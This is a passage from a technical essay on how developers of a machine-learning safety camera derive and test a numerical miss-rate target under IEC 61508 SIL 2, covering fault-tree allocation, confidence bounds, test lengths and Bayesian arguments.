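| IEC 61508, third edition | In the 2025 draft, SILs can apply to the hardware for all three AI classes; class II software also needs TS 22440 | Voting on parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026; not yet published |
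| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Target failure rates and confidence intervals for tests of learned functions | Published in January 2024; guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Not settled; part 1 will contain requirements for AI in safety functions | In development; comments on the part 3 draft closed in April 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | Acceptance criteria and validation targets, with values chosen by the developer | Published in 2022; road vehicles only |
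| ISO/PAS 8800 | Error rates as evidence in a safety case, with no prescribed values | Published in December 2024; road vehicles only |
| EASA concept paper | Failure rates for machine-learning models, in the 2023 proposal | Final second issue published in March 2024; guidance |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Performance against thresholds, as a pass mark | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 |
| EN 50716, draft amendment | No rate for learned functions | Draft circulated for comment in April 2026 |
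| EU Machinery Regulation | No failure rate | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

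## Setting a numerical target for the learned component

No published standard states how many people the camera may miss, so its developers have to derive a figure from the limit on the whole safety function, which at SIL 2 is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Failures of the image sensor, processor, relay and brake account for part of that limit, and the network's misses have to fit within the rest.

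### From the hourly limit to a single entry

Suppose the engineer gives the hardware half of the limit and keeps the other half, 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, for missed people. With two entries an hour, the allowance for each entry is

(5 × 10⁻⁷) / 2 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷

or one miss in four million entries. At 17,500 entries a year, that is one miss in about 228 years. In the dry season the network missed one entry in 10,000, which is 400 times too many.

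The equal split is arbitrary, but even if the hardware never failed and the network got the whole limit, the allowance would only double, to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per entry. The demand rate matters more. When a maintenance crew enters 20 times an hour during an overhaul, the same hourly share leaves only 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per entry. An engineer who uses the yearly average of two entries an hour satisfies the definition of PFH, but the crew faces ten times the intended risk during the overhaul. The length of an entry matters too. A technician who works in the zone for an hour appears in 108,000 images, and the machine may restart if the network stops detecting them partway through.

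Developers can also do the reverse calculation, from a miss rate to an hourly rate. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) does this for driverless freight trains. It assumes that an obstacle or a stretch of degraded data occurs twice a day, multiplies that frequency by a miss probability of 0.0016, and compares the product with the railway's tolerable hazard rate. The paper gives the product as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the two factors give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Both values exceed the tolerable rate, so the error doesn't change the conclusion, but an assessor should redo such multiplications.

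### Counting only the misses that lead to contact

Most missed people are not hurt, so a developer may want to count only the misses that end in contact. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, did this for a robot arm that works next to people. Their software uses camera images to predict where a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds and draws a sphere around each prediction. The robot stops if its path could touch a sphere. A prediction failure F occurs when a joint ends up outside its sphere, and a dangerous failure D occurs when the robot also touches the person. The hourly rate is then

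PFH = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

where N is the number of safety checks per hour. The robot checks every 4 milliseconds, so N is 900,000. From recordings of human motion, the team put P(F) at no more than 0.013. To find P(D | F), they replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot and counted four contacts. The result is a PFH of at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ with 99.999 per cent confidence. (At that confidence, four observed contacts have to count as about 21.)

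This would use 95 per cent of the 10⁻⁶ allowed for performance level d, the grade that robot builders commonly aim for under the machinery standard ISO 13849, and leave 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the hardware. Thumm and colleagues call their figure necessary but not sufficient for that grade, because the standard also has requirements on architecture, diagnostics and systematic faults, and their system has only one channel. The evidence for P(F) is narrow, because all the test recordings show one person and the team removed any motion faster than 2 metres per second. The result also assumes that somebody is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of every hour.

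The factor P(D | F) can also lead an engineer to count the same fact twice. Machine builders choose the required safety level by asking how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed and whether they can get out of the way. If the camera received SIL 2 instead of SIL 3 because technicians can usually step clear, the engineer cannot also discount the miss rate for that reason. The factor is appropriate when the target is a number of injuries, as in the ISO 21448 calculation, but every miss should count towards the camera's SIL 2 limit.

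### Two populations and a threshold

The allowance for misses must also cover uncertainty about the miss rate itself. Braband and Schäbe show how, using an example system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured value, which is normally distributed in each group. If calling a left object "right" is the dangerous error, its probability is the α given earlier, 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ), where z is the threshold and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the left group.

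They work with the SIL 1 limit for low-demand functions, a probability of 0.1 per demand. Half goes to the hardware and the other 0.05 to the algorithm, which they divide as

0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

Here γ is the probability that a confidence limit is wrong. The formula contains 2γ because α depends on two pessimistic limits, one for m and one for σ, and each can be wrong.

The paper doesn't put in data, so suppose the developers measure 100 objects of each kind. The estimated means are 0 and 8, both spreads are 1, and the threshold is 4. Using these estimates directly gives α = 1 − Φ(4), or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

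The true spread of the left group may be larger than 1, and its true mean may be higher than 0. Both would push more left objects past the threshold. The upper limit on the spread is the estimate multiplied by √((n − 1) / χ²), where n is the sample size and χ² is the value below which a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom falls with probability γ. For n = 100 and γ = 0.0125, χ² is about 70.2 and the limit on the spread is 1.188. The upper limit on the mean is the estimate plus t / √n times the estimated spread. Here t, the matching value of Student's t distribution, is 2.28, so the limit is 0.228. The error probability becomes

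α = 1 − Φ((4 − 0.228) / 1.188) ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁴

which is more than twenty times the direct estimate. With 2γ added, the total is about 0.026, well inside the algorithm's 0.05. Almost all of it is γ.

In their prose, Braband and Schäbe ask for an upper limit on the left mean and a lower limit on the right mean, which brings the two groups closer together. Their printed formulas subtract the t term from the left mean and add it to the right one, and label the limits the opposite way. The formulas agree with the prose only if t is negative. A reader who takes t as positive will move the groups apart and get α ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, a quarter of the correct value.

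### Why γ becomes the obstacle at SIL 4

The SIL 4 limit is 0.0001, and allocating half of it to the algorithm gives a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The direct estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ would meet this limit, but with γ = 0.0125, the term 2γ alone is 250 times the entire SIL 4 limit. A smaller γ doesn't solve the problem, because it widens the confidence limits, which raises α.

| | Estimates used directly | γ = 0.0125 | γ = 0.0004 | γ = 0.0000125 |
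|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the left group | 0 | 0.228 | 0.346 | 0.442 |
| Spread of the left group | 1 | 1.188 | 1.301 | 1.401 |
| α | 0.000032 | 0.00075 | 0.0025 | 0.0055 |
| α + 2γ | | 0.026 | 0.0033 | 0.0056 |

The sum is smallest near γ = 0.0004, where it is still 33 times the SIL 4 limit, so no choice of γ meets the limit with a sample of 100. The developers would need roughly 30,000 objects of each kind, and in a sample that large about one left object should lie beyond the threshold.

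Part of the obstacle comes from the method. In ordinary statistics, γ is the share of samples for which the procedure produces a wrong limit, not the probability that this particular limit is wrong. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that adding γ to a failure probability requires a Bayesian reading, in which the developers start from a prior distribution for the unknown mean and spread. Under that reading, developers can drop γ and average the error probability over all plausible means and spreads. With the standard non-informative prior, the average is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, twice the direct estimate. The sum α + 2γ is much larger mainly because it counts every wrong limit as a certain error.

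Both calculations assume that the values are normally distributed. If one left object in 1,000 is damaged and gives a value on the wrong side, the true error probability is at least 0.001, and a sample of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such object. The camera is an even harder case because its images do not follow a known distribution and its allowance of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per entry is 400 times smaller than the SIL 4 limit per demand.

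An engineer can also leave the doubt out of the sum and report it separately as a confidence level, as Thumm and colleagues do with their 99.999 per cent. The budget then contains only failure rates, but somebody still has to decide how much confidence is enough, and IEC 61508 has no general rule on this for learned components.

### Bounds from learning theory

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using a *generalisation bound* where other engineers would use a measured error rate. Training selects the model that does best on the training data, so the error on those data is usually too flattering. A generalisation bound corrects for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h that training could have produced satisfies

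true error(h) ≤ training error(h) + f(H, D, δ)

where H is the set of possible models and D is the training data. The term f grows with the variety of models in H and shrinks as the data increase.

Pai proves that if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a classifier's expected loss on new inputs is exactly its probability of failure, p. A bound on the true error is therefore also a bound on p, and Kaindl and Kramer use it to calculate the hazard rate of the whole system. If the result is too high, the developers add data and train again.

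A textbook bound shows the difficulty. If H contains a finite number of models and there are n training images, then

f = √((ln |H| + ln (1/δ)) / 2n)

A small network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln |H| is about 22 million. With a million training images, f is about 3.3. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is useless. Reducing f to the camera's 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ would take more than 10²⁰ images.

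Kaindl and Kramer call their proposal a vision, and they know that classical bounds fail for deep networks. In 2020, the newer bounds they cite were still orders of magnitude above the measured errors, although the bounds ranked models in roughly the right order. Such a bound can help a developer choose between two candidate networks, but the developer cannot use it to set the number for the camera's budget.

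The bound also assumes that the training data and the situations encountered in service come from the same distribution. Kaindl and Kramer concede that adding difficult cases in each round of retraining may break this assumption. δ is the probability that the bound fails, so anyone who counts γ against the budget should also count δ.

### The IEC's specification for safety sensors

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, start from a document that already concerns sensors. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), also known as IEC TS 62998-1, covers sensors that protect people, in cases where the standards for particular products lack the necessary provisions. Morikawa works for the Japanese company Witz and Matsubara at Nagoya University. They apply the specification's probability limit to trained models:

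P > 1 − L / D

P is the probability that the output is safe, L is the upper limit on PFH, and D is the number of demands per hour. If the camera is allocated the whole SIL 2 limit and there are two entries an hour, P must exceed 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷. This is the same division as before, except that none of the limit is set aside for the hardware.

The specification also has a table of performance classes. Morikawa and Matsubara match SIL 3 to class E, which requires P above 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, so SIL 2 should correspond to class D, at 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The formula gives these values for the full SIL limits at four demands an hour, so class D matches the camera's half share at two demands an hour. On a machine that people enter 40 times an hour, an engineer who used the class D value would allow ten times as many misses as the full SIL 2 limit permits.

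Their example is a model that measures distance, with normally distributed errors. To reach class D, the permitted range has to extend about 5.2 standard deviations to each side. If the standard deviation is 4 centimetres, the machine has to tolerate errors of up to 21 centimetres. But few developers could show that errors follow a normal distribution that far out. If the model mistakes the edge of a cabinet for the technician once in a million readings, the error rate is four times the class D allowance, however precise the other readings are. The camera outputs only "person" or "no person", so its errors have no standard deviation, and P is its detection rate.

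Morikawa and Matsubara rated five ways of bringing trained models closer to the functional safety standards. This approach and reliance on a long record of use, which rules out retraining, tied for the lowest total rating for cost and difficulty. The ratings are rough, and the researchers caution that the specification is not widely used and that each industry should discuss whether it applies.

### Working down a fault tree

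Kläs and colleagues derive the learned component's share from a fault tree instead of starting with a fixed half. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, so the share depends on the system's architecture. In the camera's tree, the machine keeps running if the hardware fails or the network misses the person, so the two probabilities are added. If a second, independent safeguard also had to fail, that sum would be multiplied by the safeguard's failure probability, and the network could receive a larger allowance.

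They then lower the target to allow for known weaknesses in the evidence. In their stop-sign example, the target is 2 misses in 1,000, and allowing for use outside the intended scope lowers the rate that testing must show to about 1.5 in 1,000. If one test label in 1,000 is wrong, they assume the worst case, that each wrong label hides a miss, which lowers that rate to 0.5 in 1,000. A mechanism that reliably flags 30 per cent of the component's misses raises the rate to about 1.1 in 1,000.

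Under the same rule, the error rate of the camera's labels would have to be below one in four million, which no team of annotators could achieve. The developers would need another record of who was in the zone, such as one from a light curtain (a row of light beams that registers anyone crossing it) around the test area.

Pai extends the calculation to single images. His alerting system for taxiing aircraft has a safety objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour, of which an earlier analysis allocated 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the network. Aircraft encounter two no-entry signs per flight on average, so he halves that figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. The system takes 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of images, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ and so meets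 the objective.

This rule works only if the misses are independent. Under it, a camera that missed people in 4.5 per cent of images would meet the target miss rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per entry. But if 12 successive images of a crouching technician look so alike that the network misses all of them or none, the miss rate per entry is 4.5 per cent, 180,000 times the target.

Pai also had to change the fault tree. Aviation fault trees conventionally leave out software errors, and he describes adding an event for the network's insufficient performance as a departure from that practice. He corrected the earlier analysis, which had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, although an alert can be missing while all the equipment is working.

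### Spending a hardware budget on a design weakness

All these allocations use an allowance that conventional calculations reserve for random hardware failures. The learned component's misses come from its design, and IEC 61508 controls design faults through rigorous development. When both kinds of failure count toward one target, a developer can offset more misses with fewer hardware failures. If the engineer adds a second relay and the hardware rate drops from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, the network's allowance rises from 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ per entry, although the network is no better at detecting people in grey.

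Fire and gas protection avoids this trade by keeping the numbers separate. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) describes a technical report from the automation society ISA that treats detector coverage and the effectiveness of the final action as separate factors from the probability of failure on demand. If detectors cover 90 per cent of leaks, the response works in 95 per cent of cases and the equipment fails on 1 per cent of demands, the overall performance is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 85 per cent. Applied to the camera, this method would give a SIL 2 rating for the hardware and a separate detection rate of 9,999 entries in 10,000. Both numbers would be correct, but the machine would still run with an undetected person in the zone at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 200 times the SIL 2 limit, so a buyer who saw only "SIL 2" would be misled.

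Kläs and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that the standards set the target for the overall safety function, so active systematic faults count against it too. This is convincing about which faults should count. The standards separately require developers to reduce faults as far as reasonably practicable, so developers who fitted a better relay would still have to work on the errors involving grey overalls.

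The IEC's committee for machinery seems to accept a similar combination. It is turning IEC TS 62998-1 into a full standard. The draft, IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026) (Slovenian for "safety of machinery"), treats the ability to detect a person as part of systematic capability, and so as a matter of design, but it also has a table of minimum probabilities for correct decisions at a high demand rate. The project record, IEC's *Safety of machinery*, shows that the draft was approved in May 2026 for registration as a final draft, which the IEC expects in February 2027.

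If the target covers the whole function, however, an even split between hardware and network is too generous because it leaves nothing for faults in the ordinary code, such as a wrong count of "person" outputs before the machine stops. Conventional calculations also allow nothing for these faults, but the omission is less obvious when the hardware uses only a fifth of the limit. The camera's engineer could give 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour each to the hardware and the network and leave 2 × 10⁻⁷ unassigned. The network could then miss no more than one entry in five million. No measurement supports the size of that reserve, but an assessor can at least see and challenge it.

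## Showing by test that the target is met

If the engineer keeps half of the SIL 2 limit for the hardware, the camera may miss at most one entry in four million. The developers can't determine the miss rate by inspecting the network's millions of weights, so they have to watch people enter the danger zone, count the misses, and infer from the count how large p, the probability of a miss at the next entry, could be.

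### What a test without misses shows

The chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* explains the inference with an urn of white and black balls. Each ball stands for one run of a program, white if the output was correct and black if it was wrong. Somebody stirs the urn, draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. For the camera, each ball stands for one entry into the danger zone, and a black ball is a miss. If a share p of the balls is black, the chance of drawing n white balls in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

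Testers who have seen n entries without a miss do not know p, but they can rule out the values of p that would have made such a clean run unlikely. By convention they draw the line at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p the logarithm ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Hence

p ≈ 3 / n

and the testers may claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below this value. After 300 clean entries p is below 0.01, and after 3,000 it is below 0.001. For 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. The same rule works for time: after t hours without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/t per hour.

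A 95 per cent confidence level, like Braband and Schäbe's γ, describes the test procedure, not the system tested. A camera whose p is 3/n or worse gets through n entries without a miss at most one time in 20. If a manufacturer submits only such cameras, a few will pass, and all of those will be bad. Many engineers nevertheless read 95 per cent confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement, and Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) describe it that way in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*.

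### The figures for each SIL

Substituting the SIL limits for p gives the length of test needed for each level. Ladkin and Littlewood use the upper limit of each band, which is the highest failure probability the level permits. The table in Annex D of IEC 61508's part 7, which Daniels and Tudor reprint, gives test lengths ten times as long as theirs.

| SIL | Clean demands, upper limit | Clean demands, Annex D | Clean hours, upper limit | Clean hours, Annex D |
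|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300 | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 2 | 300 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ |

All of these are for 95 per cent confidence. The two sets differ because Annex D uses the lower edge of each band. Its 3 million hours for SIL 1 correspond to a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is the limit for SIL 2. Whatever the committee's reason, the stricter figure is useful because it leaves nine tenths of the function's allowance for the hardware, while software that only just meets the upper limit uses all of it.

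Authors sometimes mix the two conventions. Braband and Schäbe give 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1, which comes from the lower edge, and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4, which comes from the upper limit. Their figures are therefore a factor of 100 apart, although the limits for those levels are a factor of 1,000 apart. Their earlier paper, *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015), gives 3 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1, which follows the same convention as their SIL 4 figure. The reprinted Annex D table gives 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99 per cent confidence, which must be a misprint for 4.6 × 10⁶ because it is fewer hours than the table gives at 95 per cent.

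A worse mistake is to use the wrong half of the table. Schäbe and Braband's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that the machines had delivered about 50,000 treatments without incident before the first overdose, and count these as 50,000 operating hours, well short of the 300,000 for SIL 1. At their assumed 20 patients a day, the true figure is nearer 20,000 hours. The column for demands applies only to functions that act no more than about once a year, but an assessor who looked up 50,000 there would find it more than enough for SIL 4.

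At two entries an hour, 30,000 entries without a failure would only show that the camera's failure rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That bound is 200 times the SIL 2 limit, so it would be the same mistake to conclude that the camera qualifies for SIL 4.

Engineers call an argument from a program's service history, the kind Annex D covers, *proven in use*. Some industries set thresholds for this argument far below what the arithmetic requires. According to Schäbe and Braband, the railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation and two years of experience with different equipment for SIL 3 and 4. A million hours without a failure only show that the rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 30 times the SIL 3 limit and 300 times the SIL 4 limit. That may be reasonable as one piece of evidence among several, but it is not enough on its own to support a SIL 3 or 4 claim.

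### Twelve million entries

For an allowance of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per entry, the camera needs 3 / (2.5 × 10⁻⁷) = 12 million entries without a miss. At two entries an hour, that takes one machine 6 million hours, or about 685 years. If the engineer also reserves part of the allowance for coding faults, leaving one miss in five million entries, the figures rise to 15 million entries and 856 years.

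Developers who count images instead of entries will conclude that they need far less testing. At 30 images a second, 12 million images are 111 hours of video. But successive images of one crouching technician are nearly identical, so each whole entry must count as one test. Ladkin and Littlewood justify this for software in general. If a program returns to the same starting state after each cycle, testers can treat the entire sequence of inputs in that cycle as a single input. The counter that stops the machine after two "person" outputs does depend on earlier images, but it resets when the zone is empty, so it starts each entry in the same state.

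Testers can shorten the wait by staging entries, but at one a minute, day and night, they would need 23 years to stage 12 million. A thousand cameras in a thousand factories would collect as many natural entries in about eight months, but the test would measure only the average miss rate across the factories. Suppose 999 of the cameras never miss an entry and the last one, in a factory with unusual clothing, misses one in 5,000. The average miss rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the allowance. That factory contributes 12,000 entries, and there is a 9 per cent chance that the camera misses none of them. The whole fleet would then pass, although one camera's miss rate is 800 times its limit.

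Daniels and Tudor object to pooling for another reason. Running a million copies of a program for an hour each is not the same experiment as running one copy for a million hours. The difference hardly matters for the frozen network, which processes each image separately, but it matters for the rest of the system. For example, testing a thousand cameras for eight months won't show how three years of dust on a lens affects the system.

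Networks that meet the target also often fail the test. A network with half the permitted miss rate has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 12 million entries without a miss, and one that is ten times better than required has a 74 per cent chance. To be 95 per cent sure of passing, developers need a network nearly 60 times better than the target. Rejecting a bad network takes far fewer entries. The one in the running example misses one entry in 10,000 in dry weather, so a test of 30,000 entries, less than two years of one machine's operation, has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one miss.

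### After one miss

Suppose the testers see one miss in 12 million entries. The upper bound on p is now the value at which one miss or none would occur 5 per cent of the time, so the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74. This puts the bound at about 4 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1.6 times the allowance, and the camera fails. It would have passed with one miss if the test had been long enough.

| Misses | Factor in place of 3 | Entries needed | Years of one machine |
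|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 12.0 million | 685 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 19.0 million | 1,080 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 25.2 million | 1,440 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 31.0 million | 1,770 |

The developers have to choose a row before they start testing. If they plan for 12 million entries and extend the test to 19 million only after seeing a miss, a camera whose miss rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass. It then passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5, and more often still if they allow another extension.

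In practice a miss usually ends the test. Littlewood and Wright note that people who commission safety-critical software commonly demand the removal of every known fault, so a test consists of a fixed number of cases that must all succeed. They ask how long the next test should be after a failure and a fix. An assessor could reasonably ask for more than the original 12 million entries, even though repeating that number would already give no credit for anything before the miss. This is because the miss is evidence about the developers, whose process produced a network that made an error, and the fix may have introduced new errors.

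### Rates that no test can reach

Two papers from 1993, still cited together, set out the limits of this method. One is Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The usual target for catastrophic failure in an airliner is 10⁻⁹ per hour, so a test would have to run for 3 billion hours without failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or more than 300 years on a thousand computers in parallel. Ladkin (2016), in a talk on evaluating critical software, puts the requirement for flight control at the lifetime of an entire aircraft fleet.

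Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approach the question as a forecast. Suppose an observer starts with practically no knowledge of the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure. The chance of s more hours without a failure is

t / (t + s)

so after a clean year there is an even chance of another clean year. To be 95 per cent sure of the next year, the observer needs 19 clean years. Past success justifies trust for a future of about the same length or shorter, and a safety claim usually concerns a future many times longer than any test.

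Car makers face the same problem. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety work behind a BMW system that drives the car by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. They call building the car first and then proving its safety on the road the "Approval Trap", because the proof would need a substantial fleet and many years.

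Road tests can show that a modest target is met. In one example from Werling and colleagues, a lane-keeping assistant may drift out of lane once in 1,000 hours because a driver can correct a gentle drift, and 3,000 hours without a drift would show that it meets this target. For harder targets, they test the components separately and calculate the failure probability of the whole system. In another example, three sensors look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two report one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Werling and colleagues assume that all values of each miss probability are equally likely before testing, so the average estimate after k misses in n cases is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors err independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.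 Reaching that estimate by testing the whole car would take roughly 100,000 stops without a failure. The hundredfold reduction in testing depends entirely on the assumption of independence.

Fleets of driverless taxis offer the largest body of real-world exposure. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the American company Waymo's taxis with human drivers, using data up to the end of January 2025. The taxis had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, all of which were frequent enough to test at that mileage. For injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, the reduction was 96 per cent, with a confidence interval from 87 to 99.

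Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads, so a fleet would need to drive some 250 million miles without one to show that it does better. Even if nobody had died in any crash during the 56.7 million miles, the 3/n rule would only have put the rate below 5.3 per 100 million, more than four times the national figure. The mileage is therefore strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths. It also pools several cities and presumably many releases of the driving software, so it is better evidence of the company's record than of the current version's safety.

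### Counting what the assessor already believes

A 12-million-entry test makes no use of anything the assessor knew beforehand. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses some of that knowledge without overstating it. The assessor states only the belief they can defend, then makes the most pessimistic assumptions possible about the rest. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work of this kind that combines operating history with evidence that a program contains no faults. Nobody would claim that a network that detects people is free of faults, but a weaker belief can be used instead.

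Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure, before the test, that the network misses no more than one entry in 40 million, which is ten times better than the allowance. The assessor has no opinion about the remaining 10 per cent. The least favourable picture that fits this belief has two possible networks. The good one misses exactly one entry in 40 million. The bad one misses slightly more than one in four million, so it is unacceptable but as hard as possible to expose. After n clean entries, the odds in favour of the good network are

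(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(n × (2.5 × 10⁻⁷ − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸))

To be 95 per cent sure, an assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. One who starts out 90 per cent sure already has odds of 9 to 1, so the test has to raise them by a factor of 2.11, which takes 3.3 million entries instead of 12 million. An assessor who starts out 80 per cent sure needs 6.9 million.

An assessor who starts with a 50 per cent probability that the camera is good needs 13.1 million, more than the ordinary test requires. The ordinary test only ensures that bad cameras seldom pass, whereas this calculation gives the probability that this camera is good, which is harder to establish.

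The method is only as reliable as the initial belief. In the 90 per cent case, most of the assessor's final confidence comes from that belief and the rest from 190 years' worth of entries. Nobody has measured a link between development techniques and a miss rate of one in 40 million, and the camera's present network, which misses one in 10,000, gives no reason to expect a rate that low. With the same two candidate networks, a single miss among the 3.3 million entries would leave the assessor only 66 per cent sure. Conservative Bayesian inference is more useful where ordinary evidence can support the target, for example when earlier versions of a component have a long record at a rate of one in 1,000 and the new one has to match it.

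### Test cases that match the factory

All the figures so far assume that the test entries come from the input profile, the mix of situations in which the camera will operate. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, insists that the past and future input distributions must be identical, not just similar. He describes programs with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The maker's service records usually contain no examples of that mode. If a new application happens to produce that combination occasionally, the program stops doing its job, even though the inputs otherwise match the records perfectly.

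The target determines how closely the profiles must match, because p can rise by as much as the share of entries that differ. If the target is one miss in 100 entries, a mismatch of one in 1,000 is tolerable. For the camera's target of one in four million, the profiles would have to agree on all but a few entries in ten million, and no factory could show that its workers' clothing and movements will be that predictable.

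Ladkin and Littlewood claim more than they need to when they discuss operating systems. They argue that each sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown occurs only once, so a past record is valid only if exactly the same sequences occur again. By that reasoning no test of the camera could count, since no two entries produce the same pixels. Past and future draws have to come from the same urn, but that urn can hold millions of balls, none of which is ever drawn twice.

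The statistical model behind Annex D's table does not require uniformly distributed inputs, as the urn chapter shows. Each ball must be equally likely to be drawn, but the urn may contain common and rare kinds of input in any proportion, provided that service has the same proportions. A uniform sample of all possible camera images would not meet this condition, because it would consist almost entirely of coloured noise. exida's *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels Achieved* reports simulations in which the table's confidence levels did not hold when the sampled inputs were not uniformly distributed. It attributes this to the model, which it mistakenly takes to require uniform inputs.

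Annex D probably caused the confusion. Jones (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a message to the System Safety mailing list, quotes four of its conditions for test data. Two require the distribution that occurs in operation, one requires a uniform distribution over the input space, and one requires testers to cover each program property with equal probability. Jones was answering Ladkin, who had reported in a message under the same title that nearly everyone thought Annex D insufficient but that people disagreed widely about what to add. The IEC's record for the third edition of part 7 lists a revision of Annex D with new wording, explanations and examples. The IEC has also absorbed a separate specification on reusing existing software into part 3 and extended it to systematic capabilities 3 and 4.

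The *test set*, the pictures held back from training, is a poor substitute for the input profile, but developers of learned components are more often tempted to use it. The team chose the pictures, usually adding difficult cases, and most show a single moment instead of a whole entry. The team has also used the set before. Suppose the developers compare 20 candidate networks on it, and each is bad enough to have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean result. If the results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one comes out clean, and the developers will keep that one. To claim a bound, they need fresh cases that played no part in choosing the network.

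Simulation can supply millions of cases quickly, but they come from the simulator's profile. If the simulator cannot produce one kind of entry in 10,000, such as a worker carrying a sheet of polished steel, then by the worst-case rule of Kläs and colleagues the bound on p cannot fall below one in 10,000. That is 400 times the allowance, however many entries the developers simulate. The developers also need real entries to check that the network treats a rendered technician as it would a real one, and 3,000 real entries without a miss only support a miss rate below one in 1,000.

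Even a careful team can overlook part of the environment. Ladkin describes a developer who had deliberately tried to keep a program from depending on GPS signals and assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working.

### A reliable judge

Someone or something must decide whether each entry was a miss. The urn chapter gives the example of a blind person who draws balls and announces "white" or "black" at random. If every ball is white, about half the announcements will still be "black", and drawing more balls will not correct the error.

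With the camera, an error in the other direction is more dangerous. When the network overlooks somebody, the machine keeps running, the person usually walks out unhurt, and nobody records the miss. If the judge notices only a share c of the misses, the test bounds c × p, not p. If c is one half, the developers need 24 million clean entries. Annotators reviewing the video may well overlook the same people as the network, because grey overalls against a grey cabinet are hard for anyone to see, so c could be lowest for the entries that matter.

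The light curtain around the test area would be a better check, since it does not depend on colour. If it fails to register one entry in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, the bound rises by only 0.1 per cent. But if its lowest beam is at knee height, it will miss people who crawl, and the camera may miss them too. Ladkin and Littlewood add that one failure can mask another and that the record must include the masked ones. If an operator happens to press the stop button as the technician crouches, the machine stops and the camera's miss goes unrecorded.

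### Separate and rare causes

The 3/n rule also requires independent entries. Schäbe and Braband offer some support for this assumption by citing a mathematical theorem. Roughly, if a program has many separate faults, each with its own rare and random trigger, the failures taken together occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. Engineers can then count hours without knowing anything about the individual faults.

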